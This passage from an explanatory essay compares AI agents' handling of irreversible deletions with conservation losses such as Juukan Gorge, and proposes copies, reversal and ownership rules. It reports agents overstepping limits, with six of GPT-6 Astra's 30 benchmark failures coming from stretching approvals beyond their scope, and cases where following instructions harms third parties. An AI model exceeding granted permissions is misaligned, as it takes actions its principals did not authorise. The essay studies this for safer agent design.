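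This is reasonable if the robot affects only that user's home, but harder to defend when the consequences fall on someone else. In another *BARC-Bench* task, a manager asks an agent to book a meeting about putting an employee named Quinn on a formal improvement plan. Putting the details in the company calendar would harm Quinn, but the manager gives the instructions. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to clear a shared drive could in effect set a target of zero for a colleague's work.

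A public process doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Rio Tinto had a minister's permission to destroy the caves at Juukan Gorge and knew what the caves meant to their traditional owners. The law let the owners negotiate benefits in return for the use of their land, but they could not stop a particular site from being destroyed.

The decision also hurt the company. It had expected about A$135 million worth of minerals from the site. After the public outcry, its chief executive resigned and it suspended mining in the surrounding area, giving up far more than that.

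For files, ownership rules can partly fix this problem. Users could lower the targets for their own data, while only the owner or the employer could lower them for anything else. If the agent can't tell who owns a file, it should keep at least one copy. Whoever grants permission should also state what it covers, because six of GPT-6 Astra's 30 task failures came from stretching an approval beyond its scope.

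A farm robot may work on land that its user owns and still destroy the last population of a plant that other people care about. In that case the target has to come from the law rather than from the landowner, as it does for human developers.

Defaults also reflect the people who write them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their authors and reviewers were mostly researchers and engineers at a US-based workplace, and that norms may differ elsewhere.

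### Where files are easier than forests

Designers of AI agents have an advantage over conservation planners because an agent can copy a file exactly in seconds, while a newly planted wood takes decades to mature and may never become what people promised. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving copies before 15 additions to private files, and all 15 files could be restored exactly.

For many deletions, then, the agent doesn't need a precise weight. It can save a copy somewhere safe, check it, delete the original and keep the copy until the user has had time to notice a mistake. A quarry company can't do the same with a heath, because it can't store the heath for a month and put it back if anyone objects.

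Lyu and colleagues point out that agents can't each have a private copy of a live database or a running cluster of computers, because changes to these systems take effect immediately. Their software instead has each tool register a way to reverse a change before making it, for example by saving the settings that the change will replace. Weighting losses by irreplaceability remains most useful where neither copying nor reversal works, as with a blood sample or a historic building.

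Extra copies can also make a leak more likely. Ten copies of a patient's medical records are very unlikely to disappear together, but a thief needs to find only one. For data like this, the designer should set a maximum number of copies as well as a minimum, and the agent should delete its safety copy once the user no longer needs it.
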